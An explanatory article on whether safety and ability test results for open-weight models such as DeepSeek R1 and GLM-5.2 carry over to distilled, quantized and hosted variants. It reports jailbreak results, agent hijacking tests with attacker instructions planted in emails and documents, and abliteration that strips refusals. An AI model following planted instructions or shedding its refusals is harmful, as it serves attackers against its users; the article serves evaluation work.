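# Do AI Evaluation Results Carry Over to Distilled, Quantized and Third-Party-Hosted Versions of a Model?

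## The tested release, its distilled and quantized versions, and its hosts

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, change and run the model. Government institutes, universities and companies test such models for ability and for safety, which mainly means whether the models refuse requests they should refuse. Testers usually use the *original*, meaning the developer's own release at the precision and settings the developer recommends. Many users instead run a smaller model trained on the original's outputs or a compressed copy that fits on a laptop, or they pay an outside company for access to whatever version it has on its servers. These *variants* usually carry the original's name.

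A test result *transfers* to a variant when the variant gets the same result on the same test, within a stated margin. The likelihood of transfer depends a good deal on how the variant was made.

### What DeepSeek released as R1

The Hangzhou laboratory DeepSeek released its model R1 on January 20, 2025. In the announcement, DeepSeek (2025) put the code and models under the permissive MIT licence and invited others to distil from them. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out long working before it answers. It has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are used to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and offered R1 through a chat website and an official API, a paid service that DeepSeek runs itself. The API's name for R1 was "deepseek-reasoner".

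DeepSeek also published six smaller models with "R1" in their names. Each began as somebody else's model, from Alibaba's Qwen family or Meta's Llama family, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the laboratory's technical report, lists the starting points:

| Distilled model | Model it started from |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
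| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

Other people released compressed copies almost immediately. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, was already running a compressed copy of the 8B Llama model when he wrote about the release. DeepSeek published an updated R1, called R1-0528, on May 28, 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025), along with a distilled Qwen3-8B model.

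The names have caused confusion. On Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, the command `ollama run deepseek-r1` downloads a 5.2 GB file containing the distilled Qwen3-8B model. Users have to specify the model size to get the full R1, which is a 404 GB download. Ollama's page for the whole family later showed 74.1 million downloads, so many people who believe they have tried R1 may have tried an eight-billion-weight Qwen model instead. IBM's *DeepSeek* explainer warns that the distilled models are "fundamentally different from R1".

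### Distillation gives a different network

Distilling a model means training another model, usually a smaller one, on text that the first produced. DeepSeek trained each of the six models in the table for two or three passes over about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and code. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and came partly from the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

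The smaller model gets its architecture and most of its knowledge from Qwen or Llama. It receives none of R1's weights, but learns R1's way of working through problems as far as a smaller network can from examples.

The worked solutions used to train the distilled models came from an intermediate checkpoint, which DeepSeek saved after the first of two rounds of reinforcement learning (training by reward). R1 then went through the second round, whose last 400 steps rewarded helpful and harmless answers, with harmlessness scored by a separate model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. The distilled models had no such round, so any caution they show came from their starting model or from the 800,000 examples. Only the 70B model started from an "Instruct" version, one that its maker had already trained to behave as an assistant. *Safety Evaluation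 and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found that four of the six distilled models had become worse at recognising risky content, but it compared all six with Instruct versions, so for five of them it was not a true before-and-after comparison.

### Quantization moves the weights a little

Quantization keeps the same network but stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. For example, with a step of 0.1, the weights 0.11, −0.42 and 0.70 become 0.1, −0.4 and 0.7. The file then needs to hold only the whole numbers 1, −4 and 7, plus the step, which is stored once. Rounding introduces an error of −0.01 in the first weight, +0.02 in the second and none in the third. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values, so a 4-bit copy might use the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Across billions of weights, the result is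 the same network with a small error in almost every weight.

*Bits per weight* is the size of the file's weights in bits divided by the number of weights. It is higher than the label suggests because the file also stores the steps. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used a common format in which each group of 64 weights shares a step and an offset. These add half a bit per weight, so the "4-bit" copies hold 4.50 bits per weight. With groups of 32, they hold 5.00.

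A *build* is one particular quantized file, made by one method at one level from one set of weights. Three names come up constantly:

- **GGUF** is the single-file format of llama.cpp, an open-source engine for running models on ordinary computers, on which Ollama builds. Its levels have names like Q4_K_M. As Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, explains, such a name stands for a fixed mix of types, with some parts of the network getting more bits than others. One uploader's copies of the full R1 on Ollama show the effect: the Q3_K_M build takes 319 GB and the Q2_K build 244 GB, which works out at about 3.8 and 2.9 bits per weight.
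- **GPTQ** first runs sample text through the model. It then rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those still to come, so that they partly cancel the error already made.
- **AWQ** also uses sample text, to find which input channels carry the largest signals. It rescales those channels before rounding so that they lose less.

GGUF builds can also use sample text, through what llama.cpp calls an importance matrix. With all these methods, the build depends on the text chosen. Two builds of equal size can alter the network in quite different ways, so a test of one 4-bit build may not apply to another. In two small chat models, Kaya found that the errors from GPTQ and from plain rounding, both at 4.50 bits per weight, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation.

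Most of the people who make these files are registry operators and volunteers. Patodiya found no record of a functional test on the registry pages or in the files' metadata. A build also contains more than weights, and the other parts can be faulty too. In 2024 the maintainers of llama.cpp discovered that many older GGUF files lacked a setting for how to split text into tokens, so llama.cpp used a default that was nearly always wrong. Two years later Patodiya found the setting still missing from 26 of 305 builds in Ollama's official library, though 14 of those 26 worked anyway.

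### Hosts and the serving stack

A *host* is a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines and sells access to it. It may load exactly the weights that the developer published, or it may load something else. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider hosts that substitute a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy, a fine-tuned version or a model from another family. The obvious motive is to save money, but they note that a host might also reroute requests because one version is overloaded.

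Even a host with the right weights has to supply the *serving stack*, which is everything between the weights and the user. Each part of the stack can change a test result.

| Part of the stack | What it does | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | Carries out the arithmetic (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp are common ones) | Close decisions tip the other way; a bug can spoil everything |
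| Chat template | Wraps each message in the markers used in training, and may add a default instruction or the date | The model ignores instructions, or runs on past the end of its turn |
| Decoding settings | Set how randomly the next token is drawn and how long a reply may be | Repetition, erratic answers, reasoning cut off before the answer |
| Cache precision | Sets how many bits the stored intermediate values for earlier text get | Refusals and long-text tasks change although the weights have not |
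| Tool-call parser | Finds the model's requests to run an outside function and checks their format (schema) | A correct request gets lost or garbled, and the task fails |
| Filters | Screen requests and replies | Safety results describe the filter as much as the model |

R1 illustrates two of these. DeepSeek tested it at a temperature (the degree of randomness) of 0.6, with up to 32,768 tokens per reply, because always choosing the most likely token led to more repetition and to results that varied a lot between checkpoints. On Hugging Face's *deepseek-ai/deepseek-r1* page, DeepSeek asks users to keep to its settings when using the model, "including benchmarking". According to a summary by Modular, which also distributes the model, these settings include a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 and no system prompt (a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation). Outside hosts such as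 Novita AI reprint this advice, but a customer can easily send other settings, and a host can impose a lower limit on reply length.

Filters matter even more. DeepSeek's own service checks each user message against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3, which judges whether to withdraw the reply. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 scored 89.3% safe with this system and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek traced much of the weakness to copyright requests, such as requests for song lyrics, but the gap also appeared on the company's own 1,120 safety questions, where 25.2% of replies were unsafe without the filter and 8.5% with it. People who download the weights get the model without the filter, and a host's customers get whatever filter the host has built, if any, so a safety score for R1 means little unless one knows where the tester sent the prompts.

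### Three strengths of transfer

People who say a result carries over may mean that the variant gets the same average score, gives the same answer to each item, or earns the same verdict, such as "refuses reliably".

Item-by-item agreement is the most demanding kind, because if every answer matches, the average and any verdict based on that test also match. Two versions can have the same average and still answer many questions differently. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization schemes with 16-bit originals on seven standard benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about two points, while up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports a starker case, in a 27-billion-weight model that picks one option from a fixed list. Over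 31,275 questions, the 4-bit build differed from the original by a net six correct answers, yet 436 of its decisions were worse and nearly as many were better.

Dutta and colleagues explain why the gains and losses balance so well by how close each decision was. When the original model answers wrongly, its top two options tend to be nearly tied, so a small disturbance easily swaps them. Wrong answers are fewer but change more often, and some change to the right option. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a study of models that score other models' replies, gives a formula for the chance of a switch. If *m* is the original's margin between two candidates and σ is the typical size of the noise that quantization adds, the chance is Φ(−|*m*|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of one σ switches about 16% of the time, and one with a margin of two σ about 2%.

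A verdict depends on a threshold, so it can stay the same across a larger difference in scores and change across a smaller one. Suppose an evaluator calls a model reliable when it refuses at least 95% of harmful requests. An original at 99% and a variant at 96% get the same verdict, while an original at 95.5% and a variant at 94.5% get opposite ones. People are also tempted to apply a verdict to properties that nobody tested. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports a GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B whose refusal rate fell by 20.9 points while its quality score did not change, so a verdict of "as good as the original" based on quality would have been wrong about refusals.

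### Shift, churn, noise floor and margin

In an invented example, an evaluator sends 200 harmful prompts to an original model and to a variant. The original refuses 100 of them and the variant refuses 98. The variant complies with 12 prompts that the original refused, and refuses 10 that the original complied with.

The *shift* is the difference between the two rates on the same prompts, here 2 out of 200, or one point towards compliance. *Churn* is the share of prompts whose outcome changed in either direction, here 22 out of 200, or 11%. Real results can look similar. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) includes a test of DeepSeek-7B, a small model, on 320 HarmBench prompts with its cache at 4 bits. The refusal rate fell only from 51.9% to 49.7%, but the model now answered 13.3% of the prompts it had refused, or about 22. About 15 others must have changed from answered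 to refused to produce the 49.7% rate.

Whether 11% is a lot depends on the *noise floor*, which is how much results differ when the original is compared with itself or a nearly identical copy. The floor has to come from the same kind of test as the comparison. Kaya ran two unchanged 3-billion-weight chat models twice each with ordinary random sampling, and the judged outcome differed on 15.1% and 18.9% of prompts. Without randomness, a rerun gave identical text, but 8-bit copies, which are about as close to the original as a copy gets, still changed the outcome on 3% to 10% of prompts across three models, with no significant shift. Churn of 11% is unremarkable next to these figures, but it would be very large for models that only pick from a list. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested such models by restarting servers and swapping engines, batch sizes and low-level code without quantizing anything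 further, and never changed more than 0.92% of 2,400 decisions.

An *equivalence margin* is the largest shift the evaluator will treat as no difference, and it should be fixed before the results come in. Under Kaya's rule, a variant counts as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies wholly between −5 and +5 points. In the invented example, that interval runs from about −2.9 to +4.9 points, so the variant just passes. With a three-point margin it would fail, and 200 prompts would be too few to show whether the true shift was within the margin. A five-point margin might be acceptable for a customer-service bot, but it looks far too wide for requests about weapons.

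Under the more familiar McNemar's test, a split of 12 to 10 is no more lopsided than coin tosses would produce (p = 0.83). This result alone doesn't establish equivalence, because a test with very few prompts would also find no significant difference.

If the evaluator had only the two averages, 50% and 49%, they could not rule out that half of all outcomes had changed, because the averages would be the same if 52 prompts had changed in one direction and 50 in the other. Treated as two separate samples of 200, the averages are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from about −7 to +9 points, a range more than twice as wide as the paired comparison gives. Pairing gives a more precise estimate from the same 200 prompts because it removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others. It requires the original's result on each prompt, so later testers can't use it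 if the original evaluator published only an average.

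## Four views on how far a test of the original reaches

People who apply a model's published score to a laptop copy or a third-party host's service seldom have results from the same test on both versions, so they rely on an argument about how much the versions have in common. Government evaluators, model developers, researchers who test compressed models, and regulators each make a different argument, though the four overlap in places.

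### A careful test of the weights covers faithful copies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated a series of Chinese open-weight models since 2025. It is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the NIST page of that title lists assessing "adversary" systems among its duties.

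CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the method most clearly. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on July 8, and NIST (2026) published it on July 17. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without querying Z.ai's API or any outside host.

The weights came in two precisions, an unquantized 16-bit version and FP8, an 8-bit number format. CAISI chose FP8 because a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts, suggested that Z.ai serves FP8 to its own users. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for temperature, reply length, system prompt and the other settings. It then reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition for American high-school students),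 and reproduced both scores. CAISI ran this check to rule out configuration errors and to verify that quantization had done no significant harm.

CAISI's procedure implies a general argument, though CAISI doesn't state it. Everything particular to GLM-5.2 is in its weights, and anyone can download an identical copy. The serving stack can distort results, but a tester who controls it can set it up as the developer recommends, and a reproduced score is evidence that nothing has gone badly wrong. The results should therefore hold for anyone who runs the same weights in the same way. Another laboratory could also repeat CAISI's tests on the same file years later, whereas a host can change what runs behind its API overnight.

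CAISI warned, however, that tests through APIs may come out differently, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". One obvious reason is that a host may well have added filters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without any, as it would run on a user's own servers.

The limitation matters less for CAISI's own purposes. A government that wants to know what a hostile user could do with GLM-5.2 has to consider the most dangerous version available. That user can download exactly what CAISI tested, so the existence of a weaker 4-bit copy doesn't reduce the threat. They can also edit the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse, a technique called "abliteration". CAISI therefore calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easy misuse is.

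A hospital choosing a host is in a different position. It needs to know how one particular deployment behaves, and a result for the weights at their best may tell it little. I suspect

 that much of the disagreement comes from people taking an answer to the government's question and using it for the hospital's.

### The same method on other models

CAISI hasn't always been able to work this way, or hasn't always described its set-up so fully. In December 2025 it published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and referred readers to its earlier DeepSeek report for the methods. In May 2026 it described the servers and settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro but not the precision. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two institutes then worked together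 on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Tester | Version and host | Developer's scores reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Not described in the announcement | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Cloud GPUs run by CAISI, precision not given | GPQA-Diamond |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | FP8, on CAISI's cloud servers | GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 |
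| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Not the developers' own services | None mentioned |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Unnamed host, before the weights were public | None mentioned |

The British institute disclosed its choice of host in a footnote about costs. It thought its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not tried to tune them for its tasks. It also told readers not to draw conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

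Kimi K3 reverses the usual inference, because the two institutes tested a deployment and anyone who later downloaded the weights had to assume that the result applied to their copy. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The institutes published their assessment on July 23. They ran only some of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability rests on one benchmark, ExploitBench. Its 41 tasks require a model to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack.

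Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on September 17 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*), when the weights had been public for almost three weeks. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, has the tag "fp8", so the 8-bit version seems to be the release itself, and a tester who downloaded it would not have faced the choice that CAISI faced with GLM-5.2.

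### What a reproduced GPQA score shows

A reproduced score is good evidence against gross errors. If CAISI had used the wrong chat template or a corrupted file, GLM-5.2 would have been unlikely to match Z.ai's score on hard science questions.

The check is less sensitive to small losses. CAISI measured 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond with a standard error of 2.0 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 87.5% to 95.3%. A fault that lowered the score by three points could easily go unnoticed. AIME has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three points in a single pass.

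GPQA also doesn't test refusals, tool use or resistance to planted instructions, because each item is a self-contained, multiple-choice science question. Models with similar GPQA scores can behave very differently when someone asks for help with a crime. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 81.3% on GPQA, between Anthropic's Opus 4 at 78.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 86.9%. When CAISI applied a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

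A defender of CAISI's procedure can fairly reply that these are different companies' models, and that two copies of the same weights have far more in common. The comparison does show that scientific knowledge and refusals are separate properties. It doesn't show whether they diverge in a copy of a model, though quality and refusals did diverge in Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B.

Censorship is even further from what GPQA measures, because it can depend on the language of the question. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and about 7% in English. GPQA, a science test in English, can't detect a change in the Chinese figure.

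In a hijacking test, a fault in the serving stack could look like good security. In CAISI's version, the model works as an agent in a simulated office, and some of the emails, calendar entries or documents it reads contain an attacker's instructions. None of the publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2, even though CAISI picked the most effective of 31 for each situation. But a deployment whose tool-call parser loses requests might do just as well, because the agent would be unable to carry out the attacker's task even if it tried.

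CAISI measured GLM-5.2's refusals directly, on the weights it was running, rather than inferring them from the model's GPQA score. The problem arises when someone else finds that a copy gets the right GPQA score and concludes that CAISI's safety results apply to it too.

Even for ability, CAISI's mathematics results depended on the prompt as well as the weights. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, and scores were 5-10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 got 98.6% on OTIS-AIME 2025, a mock competition, and came third of the five models in CAISI's table. A score 5-10% lower would have put it last. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization usually changed accuracy by about two points at most, so a user who runs the exact weights without this prompt may get results further from the published ones than a user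 who runs a good compressed copy with it.

### The differences are serving faults that someone can find and repair

Moonshot AI, a developer whose customers complain about other companies' servers, compares outside hosts with its own API, mainly on tool calls, and treats discrepancies as engineering problems. In its view, if a host has the published weights but gives worse answers than the official API, something in the host's serving stack must be wrong. Sending the same requests to both will reveal the problem, and once the host fixes it, the original model's evaluation results will apply.

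An episode at Japan's AI Safety Institute strongly supports this view, although the faulty set-up there belonged to an evaluator. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that the institute ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where each task is worth up to 16 points. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, far below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, because of problems visible in the logs. On 32 of the 41 tasks, it had never called the scoring tool that a model must use to submit its attack code, and only 6.4% of the recorded exchanges contained any of its reasoning.

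The institute changed three settings in the software that passes tasks and tool results to the model. These controlled whether the software sent earlier reasoning back to the model, whether it kept the reasoning it received in the context, and whether it explicitly asked for reasoning mode. Calls to the scoring tool rose from 19 to 181. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37, which reversed their order. The repair brought GLM-5.3's average close to the figure of about 8.70 from its developer, Z.ai.

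Moonshot could hardly ask for a better illustration, but the same episode shows how much luck can go into finding a fault. The institute looked into its logs after a new model did much worse than an old one, when outside reports had led it to expect the opposite. The old settings had apparently hurt GLM-5.2 too, by about a sixth of its repaired score, and nobody had noticed. The institute had already published the 2.80 on October 2, 2026, with the conclusion that advanced attack skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. (It gave each task a single attempt, so part of the difference between 2.80 and 3.37 may be chance.)

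Reproducing a GPQA score might not have helped, because two of the three settings concern reasoning from earlier in a conversation, and there is none when each test question is given on its own. The institute could not say which setting mattered most.

Careful testers can also get different scores for the same model when nothing obvious is wrong. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.0% of the available points in the Japanese institute's test after the repair, 21.4% in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 scored 52% in the Japanese institute's test, 54% in Z.ai's and 61% in CAISI's, though CAISI took the best of three attempts. Anyone who compares a host's ExploitBench score with a published one and allows a margin of two points may fail a host that has done nothing wrong. Moonshot avoids much of this problem by sending identical requests to the host and to a reference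 service, provided the reference service is itself sound.

The argument also has limits. A host that quantizes a model to save memory has made a business decision, so reporting it as a bug may not persuade the host to reverse it. Fixing the serving stack also won't turn a distilled model into the original.

### Every build and deployment needs its own tests

Researchers who measure quantized models tend to want more evidence, especially about safety. Given what Kaya and Kadadekar found, someone has to send the copy harmful requests and count the refusals, because neither the original's safety result nor a good quality score for the copy is enough.

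Results can still transfer on this view, and Kaya's rule, with its margin of five points either way, is a procedure for showing that they have. But the rule shifts the burden of proof. It counts a copy as different until a large enough test has shown otherwise, whereas CAISI's procedure treats a copy as faithful once a spot check has found nothing wrong.

The usual objection to retesting every version is cost, which is a serious problem for some tests. 日本時事新聞 reported that the Japanese institute's run of GLM-5.3 through the 41 ExploitBench tasks, with one attempt at each, took 74 hours and 28 minutes of recorded running time and an estimated $679 in usage fees. Repeating this one benchmark for twenty builds and hosts of the same model would cost about $13,600.

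Refusal tests are much cheaper. If an evaluator sends 200 harmful prompts and the model writes 5,000 tokens in reply to each, the replies total a million tokens. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for that much output when CAISI evaluated V4 Pro. Someone still has to grade the answers, but on these figures separate tests are most affordable for refusals, which is where Kaya and Kadadekar argue for them most strongly.

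Access to the tests is a harder problem. CAISI keeps its hijacking benchmark and its two sets of harmful requests, on hacking and biology, private. This is sensible, since developers could train on published questions, and a list of sensitive biological questions should not be public. But a host can't run CAISI's test to show that its GLM-5.2 refuses as often as the copy CAISI tested. It can use a public set such as HarmBench, but someone would then need to run the original model on that set too.

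Even with access, the test sets are small. CAISI's hacking set has 30 requests. If a host's version gave the same outcome as CAISI's on all 30, the true churn could still be almost 10%, because at that rate 30 matches in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Those 30 matches would be a poor basis for claiming equivalence within five points.

The demand also has no obvious stopping point. Strictly speaking, a host that updates its inference engine has a new deployment. Nobody will rerun a full safety evaluation after every software update, so people who hold this view still need a way to decide which changes are too small to matter. A measured noise floor helps, but only for the kinds of change that someone has already measured.

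### Rules may presume transfer under conditions

Regulators have to decide who is responsible for a variant before anyone has run all these tests. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

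Most variants fall far below that. Quantization involves little or no training. Even if each of DeepSeek's 800,000 distillation examples had run to the full 32,768 tokens, three passes over them would total about 79 billion tokens, roughly half a percent of the more than 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. For this rule, the relevant original also appears to be Llama rather than R1.

The Commission set the threshold to allocate duties, not to describe how modified models behave. In practice, though, the makers of most variants have no duty as providers to test them again. The amount of computing power used to modify a model is also a poor guide to how much its safety changes, since removing a model's refusals takes very little.

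The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily, comes closer to a presumption of transfer. It allows a developer to do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through a full risk assessment. To qualify, the new model must have no foreseeable way of causing the harm in question that differs materially from the reference model's. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin. No known difference between the two, in safety measures or anything else, can be one that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk.

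These conditions make sense for a developer releasing a smaller version of its own model, because a less able model can usually do less damage. They work less well for a copy that has lost some of its refusals. Its benchmark scores would be the same or slightly lower, so it would meet the condition on ability and fail only if someone knew about the lost refusals. A developer who had not tested refusals would have no known difference to report.

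However, Appendix 3 of the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that results under test conditions generalise to real-world ones, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes in a footnote. If most people use a model through third-party hosts or as 4-bit files, a test of the original alone is weak evidence of external validity.

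American guidance is voluntary and deals with how to test. In January 2026 CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network, whose members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, built on that draft in its own advice to outside evaluators. The advice treats prompt format, querying method and scoring method as parts of the evaluation protocol. Evaluators who adjust the protocol as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers know about Z.ai's mathematics prompt and the three settings in Japan because of records like these.

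The same advice reveals a conflict between two aims. An evaluator should give each model the prompts and settings that suit it to find out what it can do at its best, but should imitate the conditions of use to find out how it will perform in practice. CAISI took the first approach when it adopted Z.ai's prompt, while a customer assessing a host needs the second. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't say when a result from one approach supports a conclusion of the other kind. It leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, along with tests of safeguards.

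### Where the views part

These positions differ on four questions, all of which evidence could at least partly answer. One is whether a distilled model inherits any of the original's results. CAISI's argument does not support this, because it depends on the weights being identical. Another is how much of the original's behavior a quantized copy keeps, and whether its refusals hold up as well as its abilities. CAISI accepted an 8-bit version after reproducing two ability scores, but Kaya and Kadadekar would want refusals tested directly.

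With third-party hosts, it is unclear whether the differences are mostly faults that disappear once someone reports them, as Moonshot's approach assumes, or lasting results of decisions about cost. It is also unclear whether a customer or a regulator can tell which version an API is running. CAISI avoided this second problem with GLM-5.2 by running the weights itself, but a host's customers don't have that option.

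## Do the R1-distilled Qwen and Llama models inherit R1's results?

The six distilled models contain none of R1's weights, so R1's results can carry over to them only through the text DeepSeek trained them on.

### What the training text contained

An intermediate checkpoint of R1 produced most of the roughly 800,000 training examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, that checkpoint began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only learned to continue text. DeepSeek trained it on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning before the first round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek kept the checkpoint's correct solutions, except those whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left 395,285 examples in mathematics, 211,129 in code and about 20,500 in science and logic, and DeepSeek added 177,812 general ones. DeepSeek thought reinforcement learning could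 improve the distilled models substantially, but left that to other researchers.

The general examples are much shorter than the worked solutions. Going by average length, mathematics and code make up about 92% of the text and the general examples about 6%. Most of what the distilled models could learn about when to refuse had to come from the general examples.

DeepSeek also trained V3-Base on the same 800,000 examples. The resulting model, called Dev3, became R1 after the second round of reinforcement learning, so Dev3 is in effect a distilled model of R1's own size. It scored 71.2% on GPQA-Diamond, where the finished R1 scored 71.5%, and 78.1% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where R1 scored 79.8%. The second round raised the score much more on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model picks the better of two replies to everyday requests, from 62.1% to 87.6%. Missing that round therefore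 probably made little difference to the distilled models' performance in mathematics and science. It may have left them considerably weaker in the things the round was meant to teach, which included harmlessness.

### The gap in ability grows as the model shrinks

DeepSeek tested R1 and the distilled models on the same benchmarks, including MATH-500 (competition math problems) and LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems). It sampled several answers to each question and averaged the scores.

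| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

Four of the six distilled models score within five points of R1 on MATH-500, but none do on GPQA or LiveCodeBench. MATH-500 is too easy to separate the larger models. GPQA and LiveCodeBench are harder, and the smallest model does very badly on both. Its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

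Results depend on the starting model as well as its size. The 7B Qwen model, which was built from a math-specialized model, beats the slightly larger 8B Llama model by 3.7 points on MATH-500 but trails it by two points on LiveCodeBench, although both were fine-tuned on the same examples.

Training on R1's text did make the distilled models more capable. DeepSeek took Qwen2.5-32B, the base of the distilled 32B model, and trained it for more than 10,000 steps with reinforcement learning and no examples from R1. The resulting model scored 40.2% on LiveCodeBench and 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled model scored 57.2% and 72.6%. A buyer can reasonably expect a distilled model to reason much better than other models of its size, but needs that model's own scores to know how well it reasons.

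DeepSeek's published scores for the distilled models cover only mathematics, science and programming contests. For R1, it also published results on factual recall, following instructions and repairing real software. Factual recall seems especially unlikely to carry over, because a small model gets most of its knowledge from its training before distillation.

### Less safe than which model?

People who say that distillation made a model less safe may be comparing it with R1 or with the Qwen or Llama model it started from. Some studies also compare R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. That comparison helps explain R1, but it can't show how distillation changed a Qwen or Llama model.

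Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, ran the same tests on all the models needed for these comparisons. They used the distilled 70B model, which was built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The table gives differences in the percentage of safe outcomes, so a plus sign means the model named first was safer.

| Test and number of prompts | Distilled 70B against R1 | Distilled 70B against Llama-3.3-70B | R1 against DeepSeek-V3 |
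|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, breaches of laws and company policies (5,694) | −5.6 | −6.9 | +12.8 |
| MITRE, help with cyberattacks (377) | +14.9 | −4.8 | −7.2 |
| Code interpreter, running harmful code (500) | −6.4 | −27.2 | −32.6 |
| Spear phishing over several turns (200) | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 |

The distilled model did worse than Llama on every test, though the 4.8-point difference on 377 prompts could be due to chance. It did better than R1 on some tests and worse on others. For example, it gave safe replies to 22.3% of the cyberattack prompts, compared with only 7.4% for R1.

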